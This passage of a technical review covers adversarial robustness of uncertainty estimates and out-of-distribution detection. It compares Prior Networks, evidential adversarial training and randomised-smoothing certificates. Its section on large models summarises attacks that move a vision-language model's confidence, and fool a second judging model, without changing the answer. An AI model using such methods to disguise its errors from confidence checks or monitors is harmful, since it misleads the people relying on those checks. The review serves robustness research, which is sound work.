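A detector's design can also make it more robust to attacks on familiar images than to attacks on unfamiliar ones. PRO, one of the methods in the comparison, perturbs every input in small steps that lower the model's confidence, then uses the remaining confidence as its score. When an attacker has already lowered the model's confidence on the familiar images, PRO's steps also lower it on the unattacked unfamiliar ones, which restores part of the gap. With generalised entropy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this raised the AUROC from 26.0% to 56.0%. Against attacks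 on the unfamiliar images, PRO raised the AUROC only from 3.5% to 10.5%. The 56.0% may overstate PRO's robustness, because the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score and apparently did not account for PRO's steps.

### Evidence from large models

Stoica and colleagues also tested detection on ImageNet, but not under attack, and direct tests on large vision or language models are scarce. The closest good evidence comes from a different task, telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Their attack perturbs the image by up to 8/255 to move the model's confidence up or down, and must leave the written answer unchanged, character for character. An attack that disguises an unfamiliar image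 is similar in that it doesn't need to change the model's output either.

The study tested four models on three sets of questions, using 1,000 items for each combination, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. It measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's hidden values. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven measures ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

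An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can guess from the model's original confidence, then lower high confidence and raise low confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the measures, and the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. That is worse than chance, though the attack is much weaker than the informed one. In an OOD test, the attacker would know which images are unfamiliar because they chose them, so the informed attack may be the better comparison.

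With a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images, the attack made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Using a second model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. The second model's average AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images perturbed to target only the first model, but it fell to 0.29 when the attacker could use both models' gradients.

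The attack needs the model's gradients and a separate search for every image, and its perturbations don't carry over to other models. Saving the image as a fairly low-quality JPEG shrank the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two-thirds. The study left out methods that compare several sampled answers, so it shows little about epistemic uncertainty measured by disagreement among those answers.

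*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that language models state in their answers. The models stated high confidence whatever the input, and it changed significantly only when the prompt told them to express it differently. Stated confidence that hardly responds to the input is unlikely to reveal unfamiliar inputs, even without an attacker, but the paper did not test OOD detection. The evidence that attacks defeat OOD detection therefore comes mostly from small image models.

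### What an unperturbed score leaves untested

An ordinary OOD test measures uncertainty at each test image. An attacker looks for the lowest or highest uncertainty anywhere within the perturbation budget, which depends on how steeply uncertainty changes around the image. Two uncertainty estimates can agree on every test image and have the same AUROC, even if one of them drops sharply when pixel values change by a few brightness levels.

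In the MNIST results of Feng and colleagues, the four methods scored between 83.9% and 84.1% without an attack, so the test barely separated them. Under PGD they ranged from 15.5% to 47.2%, and the method with the highest unperturbed score had the lowest score under attack. *RODEO* (2025), a paper on outlier detection, also tests a version of its detector trained without attacked images. This version had AUROC values from 69% to 99% across a dozen tests, and PGD with 1,000 steps reduced all of them to 0.0%.

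Neither random noise nor robust accuracy fills this gap. In Feng and colleagues' OOD tests, random noise changed ASA by little more than three points at most, even when PGD almost completely reversed the same network's ranking. Robust accuracy usually comes from adversarial training that teaches a classifier to keep its label steady around familiar images, which doesn't directly constrain its uncertainty around unfamiliar ones. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem where perfectly robust classification and detection are both possible, but training against label attacks alone isn't enough for robust detection.

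Robustness to perturbation matters most when someone may be trying to fool the detector. When a self-driving car first encounters fog, nobody is altering the fog to mislead its model, so the score on unperturbed inputs is a reasonable guide, provided the test images resemble what the car will encounter. People do try to fool systems that check identity documents. Designers of these systems need to test attacks that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar and attacks that do the reverse, at several perturbation sizes, with the detection threshold fixed beforehand on ordinary inputs. Even then, only a mathematical certificate can rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried.

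A collapse in OOD detection under attack also doesn't show which part of the model failed. A network first turns pixels into features and then computes its prediction from them. If a small change to an image of a house number gives it the features of a truck, later layers trained on thousands of trucks should assign high confidence to "truck". The error is then in the features, and a more accurate posterior over the later layers' weights would not help.

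## Whether uncertainty can be trained or certified to withstand attack

Most of the networks in these tests were trained only on unattacked images, so their failures don't show that every uncertainty estimate must fail under attack. Some researchers include attacks in training so that the network's uncertainty stays useful when an image is altered. Others prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's decision. Training on attacks has brought gains, but mostly in tests whose attacks were weak or ignored the uncertainty score. Proofs hold for every attack within their size limit, but that limit is small, and a stable decision can still be wrong.

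### Prior Networks trained on attacked images

Prior Networks are the Dirichlet-based models that learn to give flat distributions on unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, added attacked images to the unfamiliar ones. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{in}} \,\|\, p_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{out}} \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

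where $p_\theta$ is the network's Dirichlet distribution for an image, $p_{\text{in}}$ is a sharp distribution at the right class, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is a flat one. For a CIFAR-10 network, the second term covered CIFAR-100 photographs and fresh FGSM attacks.

A flat target for attacked images discards the label, even though the attack doesn't change the correct class. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, swapped the two distributions inside the divergence, which made training work with more classes. They also gave attacked images a wide target that still favours the correct class. With ten classes and their example settings, the target $\alpha$ for the correct class is 101 on a clean image and 2 on an attacked one, and every other class gets 1. The mutual information of the target is about 0.03 for the clean image and 0.34 for the attacked one,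 so an attacked image should get the correct label and also be flagged.

Malinin and Gales argue that an attacker must both change the predicted class and keep the uncertainty as low as on a natural image. Against an ordinary network, an attack on the label tends to do both, and training on attacks is supposed to make that harder. A Dirichlet distribution adds another constraint, because raising every raw score by the same amount leaves the class probabilities unchanged but multiplies every $\alpha$ by the same factor. An attacker who gets the probabilities right may therefore still have the wrong precision.

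To test this, they measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of ordinary images the detector rejects. A rate of 0.5 means the attacks always succeed and the detector is no better than chance. Rates above 0.5 mean attacked images have lower uncertainty than ordinary ones.

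Under ten-step attacks that ignored the detector, the rate exceeded 0.9 for an ordinary network and for Monte Carlo dropout, but peaked at 0.15 for the Prior Network trained on FGSM images. An adaptive attack swapped the outputs of the two most likely classes and searched for a perturbation that would make the network produce the swapped outputs. It reached the target class almost every time on the ordinary network and about 40% of the time on the FGSM-trained Prior Network.

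But the two networks faced different attacks. The attack on the ordinary network had to match the swapped class probabilities, while the attack on the Prior Network had to match the whole swapped Dirichlet distribution. The 2019 paper reports that the Dirichlet attack is harder to optimise and less aggressive, so it used the class-probability attack on every model, with up to 1,000 steps. The joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for the other models, including an adversarially trained one. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

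A rate of 0.25 is an improvement, especially as the perturbation budget was 30, presumably in brightness levels, and most studies use 8. But at that rate the detector rejects a quarter of ordinary images and still misses a quarter of the attacks. The attack also improved with more steps, and Malinin and Gales claim only that it takes more computation. A more efficient attack might do better, because it only has to keep uncertainty below the threshold, not match its original value.

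In later tests by Kopetzki and colleagues, a Prior Network trained without attacked images failed under PGD much as other Dirichlet-based models did. They then applied ordinary adversarial training to all four models, which made the predicted labels more robust but didn't help any model detect label attacks. This shows that robust labels don't guarantee reliable detection, but it doesn't refute the 2019 recipe, which explicitly trains models to give high uncertainty on attacked images. The 2021 version of their paper describes the effect of adversarial training as minor.

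### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which trains the network to give the same output for an image before and after an attack.

1. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ defines a Dirichlet distribution with precision $S$. The entropy of its mean is the uncertainty score.
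2. On clean images, a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}$ rewards fit to the label and penalises evidence for the wrong classes.
3. A PGD attack looks for the perturbation that most changes $\eta = \log \alpha$, whether or not the label changes.
4. A second loss penalises the drift between the clean and attacked versions, which gives the total

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta^{\text{adv}})$$

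Here $D$ is a divergence and $\beta$ sets its weight. The logarithm is useful because limiting its change limits the change in both the prediction and the precision. If no $\eta_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, then $S$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each class probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.90 can't fall below about 0.74. But training only reduces the drift on training images, and nothing bounds it on new ones.

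The goal is a low error rate among accepted inputs under attack, provided the model still accepts a set share of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{risk}^{\text{adv}}(\theta; \tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{coverage}^{\text{adv}}(\tau; \theta) > \gamma$$

The training loss doesn't contain this objective and pursues it only indirectly.

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. The main attack was AutoAttack at 8/255. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation. TRADES penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and IKL-AT applies EV-AT's divergence to ordinary raw scores. The AUGRC, given in percent, is the average share of inputs that the model accepts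 and gets wrong. The last column is calculated from the AUGRC and the accuracy under attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Implied AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| The same with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 0.93 |
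| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 0.97 |

Gains in robust accuracy can therefore come with worse uncertainty estimates. IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images is 4.6 percentage points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its uncertainty ranks its errors less well. Averaged over all augmentations and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9%, but the AUGRC worsened from 7.85 to 8.00. EV-AT had the best results on both measures, with 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52.

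The implied AUROC suggests that EV-AT's success is more modest, since its ranking under attack is no better than that of ordinary adversarial training. Its advantage is higher accuracy without a worse ranking, and much of that accuracy gain is on clean images. AWP also contributes a lot. With AugMix, another of the augmentations, removing AWP from EV-AT worsened the AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, which is worse than the 7.93 for ordinary adversarial training without AWP.

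Sournac and colleagues write that uncertainty under attack no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions, but this seems inconsistent with their AUROC values above 0.9. Those values are even higher than on clean images, where the same calculation gives 0.87 for ordinary adversarial training. The attacks probably did little to disguise the errors, because AutoAttack and PGD try to change the label, and no attack in the main evaluation is adapted to target the entropy score that decides rejection. An attack like PGD+ or ACE would be a much harder test. There is reason to expect damage, since *Towards Certification of Uncertainty* (2024) reports attacks that severely harm confidence scores without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained for robust accuracy.

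### Training epistemic uncertainty for few false alarms

Adversarial training can also target OOD detection. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, wanted detectors that work when at most 1% of ordinary images cause a false alarm. They used five networks with dropout and took 50 passes in total to estimate the mutual information $U$. During training, a one-step attack lowers $U$, and the loss includes the penalty

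$$\left( \frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \right)^2$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image, $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a random budget of up to $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.02$. The penalty is smallest when uncertainty rises in proportion to the size of the perturbation. No unfamiliar images are necessary.

The table gives the area under the part of the ROC curve with false alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images on average over that range. In the last two columns, the same one-step attack lowers the uncertainty about the unfamiliar images.

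| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary training | Uncertainty training | Ordinary, attacked | Uncertainty training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

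The gains on small images are large. An MNIST ensemble with ordinary training barely detected pure static at this false alarm rate. But neither kind of training worked well on the larger photographs. Adversarial training against label attacks didn't protect the uncertainty estimates either, with scores between 0.50 and 0.67 under attack.

The CIFAR-10 row suggests that the attack was too weak to establish robustness. The attack was meant to make the house numbers harder to detect, but it raised the detector's score from 0.68 to 0.84. The networks had been trained to raise their uncertainty in response to exactly this kind of single-step attack. Everett and colleagues left multi-step attacks to future work, and one such attack, PGD, has reversed rankings that held under FGSM.

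The target is also odd as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A budget of 0.02 is about five brightness levels, and at that budget the penalty's target is a rise in mutual information of $\log K$, its maximum. Yet the model has almost as much relevant training data for the altered image as for the original. The method trains a useful detector, but a good detection score no longer indicates that the uncertainty measures what the model doesn't know. The training also lowered accuracy by five points on CIFAR-10 and seven on the ImageNet classes, where it took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14.

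### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. Take any classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and return the class that $f$ predicts most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of this class under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

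$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two possible answers, this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The two-answer case shows why it works. Perturbing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The defender's worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, with all the copies that get the other answer beyond it. If a share $p_A$ of the copies get the first answer, this boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre of the cloud, and the first answer keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary.

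With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than three brightness levels. A perturbation that changes every value by the full budget of 8/255 is three times as long.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that the guarantee then holds with a high probability that the user chooses. The method assumes nothing about the network's architecture, so it can scale to large models.

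The guarantee applies to any decision, including the decision to reject an input. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) treats "uncertain" as an extra class and derives two radii. Within the first, the model keeps its label and stays confident. Within the second, it either keeps the label or rejects the input, so an attacker can't cause a confident error. Tramèr's reduction applies to this second guarantee, which is a form of robustness with detection.

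Suppose that with $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier confidently gives 80% of noisy copies the right label, is uncertain about 15%, and confidently gives the other 5% the same wrong label. The first radius is calculated from the 80% and the 15%, and is 0.23. The second is calculated with the uncertain copies grouped with the right ones, so it uses 95% and 5%, and is 0.41.

Rejection helped little in practice. Däubener and colleagues used the entropy of the underlying classifier and set thresholds that reduced accuracy on validation images by at most 1%. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a correct label and a certificate at each radius, for two networks with $\sigma = 0.25$. The first network had adversarial training. The second had learned to lower its confidence in the direction of adversarial examples, and a separate model removed the noise from the images before this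 network classified them.

| Network and radius | Same label, confident | Same label, rejection not used | Same label or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 0.4 | 58.9% | 60.2% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training, 0.8 | 37.9% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Lowered confidence, 0.4 | 44.1% | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Lowered confidence, 0.8 | 14.0% | 23.7% | 24.4% |

Allowing rejection raised the certified share by at most 1.7 points for any CIFAR-10 network in the study. Training for uncertainty also had a drawback. At a radius of 0.8, the second network gained less than one point of protection against confident errors, but the share certified to stay confident was almost ten points lower than the share certified to keep its label. An attacker may therefore more easily make this network reject images it would have classified correctly.

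### Certificates for familiar and unfamiliar images

Kopetzki and colleagues applied smoothing to a different decision, whether an image is familiar. For each Dirichlet-based model, they chose the differential entropy threshold that most accurately separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN images on validation data, then certified the resulting yes-or-no answer. The table gives the percentage of images for which the answer was both correct and certified.

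| Model | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 | SVHN, σ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | SVHN, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 77.6 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |

The certified share on CIFAR-10 or SVHN is meaningless without the other, because a detector that always answers "familiar" would score 100% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on SVHN. It would also be perfectly robust, since its answer never changes. With the larger noise, PriorNet matches this pattern exactly, and PostNet matches the reverse. The noise itself may cause this, if it pushes nearly all images to the same side of a threshold that was chosen without noise.

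Some certificates also apply to wrong answers. Under PostNet, about 75% of inputs had a certificate for the wrong type with $\sigma = 0.1$, and all of them did with $\sigma = 0.5$, where the average radius was 1.30. These shares appear to correspond to the CIFAR-10 images, which PostNet took for unfamiliar ones. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such inputs worse than adversarial examples. Every image within the certified radius gets the wrong answer, whereas an adversarial example has a correctly handled image nearby.

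Training on PGD attacks against the uncertainty didn't help. With $\sigma = 0.5$, all four models then gave nearly the same output for every image. Training with random noise worked better. It gave EvNet certified shares of 63.9% on CIFAR-10 and 85.6% on SVHN, so the trade-off isn't absolute, though no setting did equally well on both.

The 2021 version of the paper reports significantly greater robustness from median smoothing. Median smoothing replaces an image's uncertainty score with the median score of noisy copies of the image, so no threshold has to be fixed first. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $R$, the new median must lie between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ quantiles of the scores of the original image's noisy copies. For $R = \sigma$, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles.

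### Certificates compared with attack scores

Accuracy or detection measured under attack is an upper bound on the model's worst-case performance, because a better attack may always exist. A certificate gives a lower bound that holds for every perturbation within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. Gradient masking can't inflate this bound, because computing it never uses the model's gradients.

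The guarantee is still narrow. It applies to the smoothed model rather than the original network, and only to certified images and perturbations of limited Euclidean length. It also doesn't ensure that the uncertainty is right, as the wrongly certified images show.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Däubener and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for most networks, so certifying a test set of 10,000 images would take a billion forward passes. If each copy needed 100 posterior samples to estimate mutual information, a single image would take ten million passes. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$ at the 99.9% confidence level they used.

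A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. For one network design on ImageNet, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy without a perturbation from 69.3% to 61.1% but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 from 40.5% to 43.3%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that need less computation and offer marginal guarantees, which usually means that the guarantees hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.
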